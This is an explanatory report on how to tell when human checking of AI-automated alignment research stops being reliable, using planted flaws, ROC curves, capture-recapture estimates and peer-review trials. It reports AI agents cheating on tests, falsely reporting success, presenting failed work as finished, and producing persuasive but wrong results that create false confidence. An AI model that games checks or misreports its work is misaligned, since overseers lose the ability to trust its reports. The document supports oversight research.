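# Detecting when AI alignment research has moved beyond reliable human checking

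## What it means to lose reliable human checking

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. It concerns a system's aims, not its competence or the morality of the request. For example, an AI system that ran a huge phishing campaign for a scammer would be aligned with the scammer (Transformer, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). The field includes training methods, tests of how models behave, and attempts to work out what a model is doing from its internal states.

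People used to do nearly all alignment research. AI companies now give a growing share of it to AI agents, programs built on language models that can write code, run it, read the results and choose the next step. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human direction. People still decide whether to believe the results, and those decisions affect which models a company trains further and which it releases.

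Human checking is no longer reliable when work that passes review is flawed too often for the decision that depends on it. Nobody can observe this directly, because reviewers judged the flawed work to be sound. Three signals might reveal it indirectly: reviewers miss errors that somebody planted on purpose, human and AI judgments of the same work increasingly disagree, or evaluations reach their maximum scores while errors remain. These signals are useful only if they appear early enough for someone to act on them.

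### How much of the work AI agents do

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, much of the change came in 2025. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher there, described it in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). By then Claude wrote almost all of the research code, ran standard procedures such as evaluations and fine-tuning mostly by itself, and did most of the reading of transcripts (long records of what a model under study wrote and did). It had also passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

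In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. In a second report under the same title, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These numbers cover all of the company's research, not alignment alone. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks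 they hand over.

People have so far kept the job of judging the work. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Researchers working on safety monitoring and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) credited people with every idea they named behind the company's two latest models. Others at OpenAI complained of low-quality agent output that needs close review before anyone builds on it. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

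Agents produce more and more research, but people remain responsible for deciding what to believe. Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026, after a team of agents had outperformed two human researchers on a problem with a numerical score. It concludes that if agents can try out many ideas with little effort, the bottleneck in alignment research may become evaluation, which means making sure that experiments are sound enough for people to trust the results.

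### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks are harder to evaluate than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future model, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well.

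Fuzziness alone does little harm. People cannot easily define what a bus looks like, but they recognise buses without trouble, so they can supervise a system that labels pictures of them. The worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which people also make systematic errors, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. Such errors are common in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, a luminiferous aether that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

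AI capabilities researchers can mostly rely on a short feedback loop in which they train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training, and repeat. To close the same loop for alignment, researchers would have to observe whether a deployed model does serious harm when it has the opportunity, and nobody can safely arrange that. They therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, or trials of a technique on weaker and safer models.

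The automated audit is one example of a proxy. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown of the model under study, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model then grades the behaviour from the transcript. Leike considers this the best alignment metric Anthropic has, but a very imperfect one. Anthropic has also described evaluations such as Petri, its open-source auditing tool, as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Comparing two audit scores is a crisp task, but inferring how a more capable model would behave in situations the auditing agent never tried requires fuzzy judgment.

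Humans are more likely to lose the ability to reliably check some parts of alignment research than others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest case, they only check whether a quantitative metric improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a derivation is correct, and humanity has a fairly good record of doing this. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can't use experiments or formal methods and must rely on thinking about the question, and humanity's record is much weaker. Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research normal science, and is optimistic about automating that part, but considers some of it conceptual.

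The conceptual part may be larger than it looks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts designing metrics and benchmarks as conceptual work, even though it usually happens within experimental projects, because no verifiable signal shows whether a new metric is progress. So an agent can raise a score legitimately, but the hard question of whether the score measures the right thing was settled earlier, by judgment. Bowkis and colleagues find the same mixture in tasks that seem crisp. An agent searching for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

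Leike is more hopeful because several areas of alignment research now have numerical measures of progress, and decisions that call for research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, take up a very small fraction of the team's time. But the time a decision takes doesn't show how much depends on it. Inferring a claim about a deployed model from an audit score might take an afternoon, and the whole claim depends on that inference. Leike also acknowledges that Anthropic's research on supervising stronger models focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress.

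### How often work that passes review is flawed

Two rates describe how well reviewers tell sound work from flawed work. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of flawed items that they identify. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound items that they wrongly call flawed. With *p* for the share of all submitted work that is flawed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a piece of work is flawed although it passed review:

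P(flawed, given that it passed) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the flawed work that reviewers miss. The denominator adds the sound work that they rightly let through.

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 studies, of which 200 are flawed (*p* = 20%), and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones (*f* = 10%). Then 720 sound studies pass. With a catch rate of 60%, 80 flawed studies also pass and make up 10% of the 800 accepted. With a catch rate of 20%, 160 flawed studies pass and make up about 18% of the 880 accepted. If the catch rate falls to 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, reviewers reject flawed studies no more often than sound ones, so the share of flawed work after review is still 20%.

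The table gives the result for other values of *p*, with the false-alarm rate still at 10%.

| Share of submitted work that is flawed | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 23% | 37% |

Review can therefore become less reliable even if reviewers are as good at their job as before. If they still catch 60% of flawed submissions but the share of submissions that are flawed doubles from 20% to 40%, the flawed share of passed work rises from 10% to 23%. That is a larger increase than if the catch rate fell from 60% to 20% while the share of flawed submissions stayed at 20%. A low catch rate does little harm when nearly all submissions are sound. Rejecting too much sound work also raises the flawed share of what passes. If 20% of submissions are flawed and reviewers catch 60% of those but reject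 half of all sound work, 17% of the work they pass is flawed.

How many flawed results are too many depends on the decision. A team choosing its next experiment can tolerate one flawed result in ten, since the next experiment will probably expose the mistake. With *p* at 20% and *f* at 10%, that team needs reviewers with a catch rate of 60%. With the same *p* and *f*, a team that can tolerate only one flawed result in a hundred needs a catch rate of about 96%. Some decisions already require the stricter kind of checking. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to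 meet the company's standards. The same reviewers could be reliable enough for planning experiments but not for approving a release, so there may be no single date when reliable checking is lost.

The formula's single catch rate can also hide differences between types of error. Suppose half of the 200 flawed studies contain coding errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half draw a bad inference from good data, which reviewers catch 30% of the time. The average catch rate is still 60% and 80 flawed studies still pass, but 70 of those 80 contain a bad inference. Reviewers can therefore have a respectable average catch rate while missing most of the errors on fuzzy tasks, which may be the errors that matter most to a judgment about safety.

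### Known failure and false confidence

Alignment research on a new model can fail in two ways. Researchers may know that they haven't found a way to make the model safe, in which case they could delay or abandon it. Or they may wrongly believe that they have succeeded, and go ahead. Only the second failure needs a detector, because researchers already know about the first.

AI agents could create false confidence through sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that agents with no hidden aims could also create false confidence. They picture a sequence of models in which each generation helps to do the alignment research on the next. This work produces an overall safety assessment, a judgment drawn from many pieces of research of how likely the next model is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess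 its successor.

The argument starts from the fact that developers train agents partly on human approval. This rewards correct work when human judgment is sound, but on hard-to-supervise tasks it rewards work that looks right to people even when it is wrong. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others, without any agent having to intend this. Human researchers also want to persuade their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues hold that the pressure on AI-generated research is stronger.

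They add further reasons why reviewers may find an agent's errors harder to spot than a colleague's. Agents may make mistakes that no person would. An agent might, for instance, save a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) as "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name. Agents may come to rely on concepts that people cannot follow. Their errors are likely to be correlated, since copies of one model share the same training. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers are under pressure to read fast. Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

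Other sciences survive many undetected errors because later work exposes them, as it did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on later correction. Researchers may discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic only after a misaligned model has been deployed, when it may already have done harm.

This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is partial. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't estimate how much alignment research is flawed, because developers have since released newer models and an impossible task leaves a model no honest way to succeed. Agents did present failed work as finished, but the testers caught the behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues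 grant that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The claim that agents will make errors reviewers cannot catch is a prediction about harder tasks and more capable agents.

Leike, by contrast, is optimistic because he expects the first automated researcher that matters to be about as good as a human one, and alignment researchers should be able to read and understand its work, since it falls within their own field. For this reason he calls the present situation alignment "on easy mode", and he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people stop understanding what models do on many tasks. Bowkis and colleagues could accept all of this and still worry, because a reviewer can follow an entire argument and be wrong about whether it holds. Researchers can measure how often that happens with AI-generated alignment research, at least for errors that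 someone already knows are there.

Anthropic went further in April. Automated alignment researchers are meant to find ideas that people might not have considered, but people still have to verify those ideas. Anthropic wrote that its researchers can interpret what the agents did and why for now, but that over time people might struggle to verify what the agents propose, or the work might contain corruptions that a human reader would find hard to notice. It called the result an "alien science". These two problems call for different responses, because a reviewer who cannot follow an argument at all will usually notice and can refuse to rely on it, while a reviewer who is convinced by a corrupted argument has no similar sign that something is wrong.

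### Where a machine does the checking

People can sometimes rely on work they don't understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that no human could read it all, and none needs to. A small piece of code called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

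The communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, sets out four conditions: the hypothesis had to be formally stated correctly, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to match that formal statement, and the proof had to be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, which largely addresses the question of whether the checkers can be trusted.

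In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits to presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. The proof is alien science by the standard of Anthropic's warning, but mathematicians have excellent grounds to believe the result.

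Experts in Lean and in number theory still had to vet the formal statement of the hypothesis, but it is short enough for them to handle. They put it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Everything after that was clear-cut. Alignment researchers can have the same benefit wherever their work takes the form of a theorem, and Carlsmith counts formal methods among the best reasons for optimism about automating the field. But people still have to judge whether research shows that a deployed model would be safe, because nobody has written a formal statement of safety that experts agree on and that a machine could check the research against.

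## How planted flaws measure what reviewers catch

When no machine can check a piece of research, nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. Testers can instead plant a known number of errors and count how many the reviewers miss.

Planting flaws to test reviewers is an older idea than AI research. Radar operators who watched a screen for eight hours at a stretch rarely saw an unidentified aircraft, so surveillance systems showed them artificial ones. This kept the operators alert and measured how many aircraft they noticed. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same to programmers by secretly putting errors into their code. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version for alignment research, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to catch them with other agents' help.

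### Building the test

Testers start with studies they have good reason to think are sound. Otherwise a reviewer might report a serious error that was already there and get no credit for it. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) plants errors in machine-learning papers that a major conference accepted in 2025. Acceptance gave some assurance of quality, and choosing recent papers made it less likely that the AI reviewers had seen the originals in training. Alignment researchers could also rerun each study's code before using it.

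Testers then insert the flaws. Xi and colleagues had a language model list each paper's main claims and then rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, some by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. In an alignment study, a tester might swap two columns of audit scores, or extend a conclusion about a small model to a much larger one.

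The flaws should vary in difficulty. If they are all easy, reviewers will catch nearly all of them until their ability has fallen a long way. Litvak had to replace a first set of errors for this reason. If they are all very hard, the catch rate starts near zero and can't fall much further. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant. In mathematics, these ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units could not match.

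Labels for how subtle a flaw is can be wrong. Some of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues labelled subtle were typos, and AI reviewers found errors of that kind more often than "clear" ones such as a contradiction between a paper's methods and its results. It is safer to try the flaws out first on reviewers who will not take part in the real test. Xi and colleagues instead asked a fresh copy of the model that had written the errors to find them, and threw out the ones it found. This left only 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. Filtering this way makes a benchmark demanding, but a test meant to track ordinary review should keep some easy flaws, or its catch rate will be misleadingly low.

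Testers then mix the flawed studies with untouched ones so they can measure the false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues made one clean copy of each paper and three with about four errors each. Human reviewers should see only one copy of any study, because comparing two would reveal the changes.

Reviewers must not know which studies contain flaws, or how many do. A reviewer who expects half the studies to be flawed will probably read more suspiciously than one who expects one in twenty. Hiding who did the work also helps. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, removed authors' names, acknowledgments and reference lists from the manuscripts. For automated research, testers would hide which agent or person produced each study. They could also slip the studies into the normal review queue, provided they record every planted flaw and remove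 it before anyone relies on the work.

Reviewers should have the same time and tools as in their normal work. If they usually spend an hour on a study, a test that gives them two days will overstate what they catch.

Finally, testers repeat the exercise at intervals with new flaws, since reviewers may remember the old ones, but the new flaws may happen to be harder to find. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers made 408 faulty versions of 17 programs that all did the same job, putting a single error in each version. They could not make the errors equally hard to find, though they could make them as hard as they liked. One remedy is to prepare a large pool of flawed studies at the start and draw each round from it at random, so that average difficulty stays about the same.

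If the catch rate falls on a fixed pool of old studies, the reviewers have become less careful or less able. But checking can also become unreliable because new research is harder to judge, even when reviewers are as good as ever, and a fixed pool cannot reveal that. Testers therefore also need to plant flaws in the agents' latest work. If reviewers do worse there but hold steady on the old pool, then the new work is probably harder to judge or the flaws planted in it are harder to catch.

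### Scoring what reviewers report

A reviewer can reject a flawed study for the wrong reason, so testers should record whether the reviewer named the planted flaw or only suspected a problem. Xi and colleagues counted an error as found only if the AI reviewer pointed to a passage the error affected. They allowed at most ten passages, each of limited length, because a reviewer could otherwise succeed by highlighting the whole paper.

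Zubeldia and colleagues had three language models from different companies vote on whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted flaw. Without seeing the votes, a team member checked 132 of these decisions, all about a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted a match and the team member did not, so the automated scoring may slightly overcount catches.

Complaints about untouched studies are harder to score, because there is no answer key and an untouched study may contain a real error. The model judges agreed with each other much less on these complaints. Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate", which is the share of a reviewer's complaints that are false, not the share of sound studies that the reviewer wrongly calls flawed. If a reviewer makes ten complaints about every sound paper, of which nine are fair minor points and one wrongly alleges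 a fatal error, its false-positive rate is 10% even though it wrongly calls 100% of sound papers flawed.

### The ROC curve

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw. If a team's catch rate rises from 60% to 80% while its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 25%, the reviewers may have become better at spotting flaws, or only more willing to reject work.

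To find out which, testers can ask reviewers to rate every study from 0 (certainly sound) to 100 (certainly flawed). Any rating could serve as the cut-off for rejection, and each cut-off gives one catch rate and one false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible cut-offs. Reviewers who only become stricter move along the same curve, while those who get better at telling flawed work from sound work move to a higher one.

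The area under the curve condenses this into one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed study gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer who is guessing scores 0.5 on average.

For example, suppose a reviewer gives four flawed studies ratings of 90, 70, 60 and 20, and four sound studies ratings of 50, 40, 30 and 10. Rejecting everything above 55 catches three of the flawed studies with no false alarms. To catch the fourth, the reviewer would need a cut-off just below 20, which would also reject three of the four sound studies. The flawed study has the higher rating in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one flawed and one sound study, so the area is 13/16, or about 0.81.

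If the area drifts towards 0.5 over several rounds, reviewers are losing the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, however strict or lenient they have become. But the area averages over cut-offs that nobody would use, so a team still needs the catch rate and false-alarm rate at its actual cut-off to work out how much accepted work is flawed. Suspicions that are right by luck also raise the area, for instance when a planted passage differs slightly in style from the text around it. A team with a high area whose reviewers rarely name the flaw should check for such giveaways.

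### Estimating the errors nobody planted

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers have missed. Software engineers adopted this method, called error seeding, in the early 1970s, and it works the same way as estimating the size of a wild animal population. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter of a software-testing textbook, explains it with a lake of chub, a kind of fish. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and release them. Fishermen later catch 300 untagged chub and 50 tagged ones, which is one in twenty of those tagged. If untagged chub are equally easy to catch, the 300 are also one in twenty, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub.

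Now suppose that testers plant 20 flaws in a collection of studies. Reviewers find 12 of them, along with 9 errors that nobody planted. Then:

unplanted errors ≈ unplanted errors found × (flaws planted / planted flaws found) = 9 × 20/12 = 15

Reviewers have found 9 of these 15, so about 6 remain.

The estimate assumes that planted flaws are as easy to find as real errors. The chapter warns against estimating the number of trout in a lake by counting chub, since one may be easier to catch than the other. If reviewers catch 60% of planted flaws but only 30% of real errors, the 9 real errors they found imply a total of 30, of which 21 remain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether planted flaws resemble the errors that AI agents make.

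The 9 unplanted errors that reviewers reported must also be genuine. If 3 of them are false alarms, the estimate drops to 10 errors, 4 of them not yet found. The planted flaws also must not change how well reviewers find the real ones, for instance by distracting them. Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable sign that a blatant error drew AI reviewers' attention away from others in the same paper. But every altered copy contained several errors, so they could not test whether the presence of planted errors affects what reviewers find.

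Even when all of this holds, small numbers make the estimate rough. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. The number of errors remaining could then be from 2 to 16.

Another method has two reviewers check the same work separately and needs no planted flaws. It also comes from wildlife research, where the biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used marked fish to estimate plaice numbers in 1896. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992.

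Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors, a second finds 8, and 4 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the errors the first one missed, then 8 is 40% of the total, so the total is 20. Together the two found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different errors, so about 6 remain.

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general argument. Let *N* be the number of errors, and let the reviewers find any given error with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. On average they find *Np*₁ and *Np*₂ errors, and *Np*₁*p*₂ in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *N*:

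*N* ≈ (errors found by reviewer 1 × errors found by reviewer 2) / errors found by both = 10 × 8/4 = 20

This assumes that the reviewers work independently, that everything they report is a real error, and that someone can tell when two comments describe the same error. It also assumes that all errors are equally easy for a given reviewer to find, which is rarely true. If the reviewers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

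Suppose the studies really contain 40 errors, of which 20 are of the kind just described and 20 are bad inferences that neither reviewer can see. The reviewers still find 10 and 8 errors, with 4 in common, and still conclude that 6 remain, when 26 actually do.

The blind spot need not be total. Take 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds 18 on average, with 13 in common, because both mostly find the easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 25 instead of 40. Since the two have found 23 different errors, they would conclude that only 2 remain, when 17 do. In general:

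estimated total ≈ *N* × *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ / (*p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + *cov*)

Here *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the reviewers' average chances of finding an error, and *cov* is the covariance of their chances across errors. When errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other, *cov* is positive and the estimate is too low. If the reviewers specialise in different errors, *cov* can be negative, which makes the estimate too high.

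Planted flaws show how far the two-reviewer formula can undercount errors, because the true total is known. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Skepthical, a reviewing system they built, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers. Skepthical caught 71% and Claude Code caught 61%, and the correlation between their catches was 0.27. From these figures, the formula would estimate a total of about 155 errors, with 9 missed by both systems, when about 31 had escaped both. Correlations between the reviewers that the team compared ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54, so this pair's was among the weaker ones. Adding reviewers does not help if they all miss the same kind of error, and the overlap between their catches cannot be used to count such errors. Between them, the systems that Litvak tested caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven that they all missed were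 deletions.

Software engineers had the same problem with human inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that the estimates are too low because software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) reported that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. More elaborate versions allow for some errors being harder to find than others, but Briand and colleagues noted that even the best of these occasionally gave very inaccurate estimates.

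If two alignment researchers use the same AI assistant to review a paper, both will tend to report what it flags and overlook what it misses. Their lists will overlap heavily, so the formula will give too low an estimate of the flaws that remain. A similar estimate from error seeding is not very reassuring, because planted flaws that are too easy to find also make the estimate too low.

### How large a test has to be

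Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted flaws in spring and 18 of 40 in autumn, a fall from 60% to 45%. If their true ability had not changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 18% of the time. The fall is therefore not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a probability below 5%.

The required size of a test depends on how small a fall it must detect. The usual approximation for the number of flaws in each round is:

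*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the true catch rates before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test will detect a fall from *c*₁ to *c*₂ four times out of five. For a fall from 60% to 45%, the formula gives about 170 flaws in each round. With 40 per round, the test would detect it only about 27% of the time.

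| True catch rate falls from 60% to | Planted flaws needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 385 |
| 45% | about 170 |
| 40% | about 95 |
| 30% | about 40 |

A test with 40 flaws per round can reliably detect a fall in the catch rate only if the rate at least halves. A team that wants to detect falls but not rises can use a one-sided test, which needs about 134 flaws per round instead of 170 to detect a fall to 45%.

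Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of studies without planted flaws. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 of these per round. If each of the other studies has one planted flaw, a full round involves about 370 reviews, or 740 hours of expert time at two hours per review.

Testers can save work by putting several flaws in each study, but the formula assumes that each flaw is caught or missed independently. A reviewer who is tired or skims a study may miss every flaw in it. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of flaws each reviewer sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one reviewer's results. If each reviewer sees 10 flaws, *ρ* is 0.1 and different people take part in each round, the number of flaws needed rises from 170 to 323.

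A team could instead plant a few flaws every month and combine the results. At 40 a month, it would need more than four months to collect one round of 170, so any warning would come later. Frequent testing also produces false warnings. If nothing has changed, 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

### Testing reviewers together with their tools

Researchers who review AI-generated work often use AI to do it, so the test has to measure the reviewer and the AI tool together. Testing either one alone would not show how much flawed work gets through when the tool reads the code and suggests problems and the reviewer decides which suggestions to believe.

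Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code with the same model and software, changing only its instructions. Compared with a one-sentence request for a referee report, detailed instructions raised its catch rate by 32 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 39 points on machine-learning papers. With the detailed instructions, the agent wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts to check the astrophysics papers; with the short request, it wrote none. Testers should therefore record the model version, instructions, software and time limit in every round. If the company updates its assistant between two rounds, the catch rate may rise or fall even though the people have not changed.

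Scoring people without the tool as well would show how much review depends on it. If the catch rate with the tool stayed at 80% over a year while the rate without it fell from 60% to 20%, review would still work, but people would be much less likely to notice if the tool began to miss some type of error. It would also help to score the tool alone. If it also catches 80%, the human reviewers may be adding little. If a person with the tool does worse than a person alone, reviewers are probably trusting the tool when they shouldn't. For a fair comparison, testers would assign studies to these conditions at random. Each condition would need its own 170 flaws to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%.

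A low score without the tool isn't reason alone to reject the work. No one could check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis unaided either, but that proof went through checkers with formal guarantees. An AI assistant that reviews alignment research has no such guarantees, so its users have to rely on its record in tests, including tests on flaws that people can no longer find without it.

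## What planted-flaw experiments have found

In the 1990s, medical journals tested peer reviewers by planting errors in papers. The results show how much reviewers miss in research written by humans, which is the baseline for any claim that people have lost the ability to check AI-generated research.

### Medical reviewers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997) reported in *Peer review*, an editorial about the early results, that the median was also two, nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

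Godlee's team tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 flaws found. One group received the paper as ordinary work and did not know about the study. Its results did not differ significantly either, so the low counts probably didn't result from reviewers treating the exercise as artificial.

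Reviewers may have seen more flaws than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of the 221 reviewers and later a professor at Oxford, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but they never asked her to. A reviewer who stops after three flaws scores at most three out of eight, even if a longer review would have found more.

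In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 609 BMJ reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. Reviewers received one paper before the training, a second two to three months after it, and a third about six months later.

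On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer significant. Most people who attended the workshop had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

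Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Every paper in the trial was badly flawed, so the trial could not measure false alarms or rule out that training had only made reviewers more inclined to criticize.

Some reviewers searched for the papers and found that they came from published articles. A few of them assumed the work must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder. Similar tests of alignment researchers, who constantly search the literature, would work better with unpublished studies.

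### Which errors medical reviewers found

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) re-examined the same trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* to see which errors reviewers had caught. Across all groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning participants to the groups being compared. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Medical researchers learn early to check how a trial assigned its participants, which may explain why reviewers found this error more often than the rest. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, and said reviewers were especially likely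 to miss errors concerning a study's context.

These percentages measure how many errors reviewers found, which is different from how often they rejected a flawed paper. Untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but three-quarters of the reviewers recommended rejecting it. A reviewer needs to notice only one or two serious errors to reject a paper that contains nine. A paper with a single serious error is much more likely to pass. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing that error, the paper passes 71% of the time, unless the reviewer objects to something else.

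Individual reviewers also differed widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors each reviewer caught in the first paper. If every reviewer had caught each error independently with a 29% chance, the standard deviation would have been about 1.36. The actual variance was nearly twice what it would have been in that case.

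That ratio gives an empirical value for *ρ*, the correlation between one reviewer's results, which helps determine how large a test must be. With nine errors per reviewer, 1 + (9 − 1)*ρ* = 1.96, so *ρ* is about 0.12. The true value could be somewhat higher, because the calculation treats all nine errors as equally easy to find.

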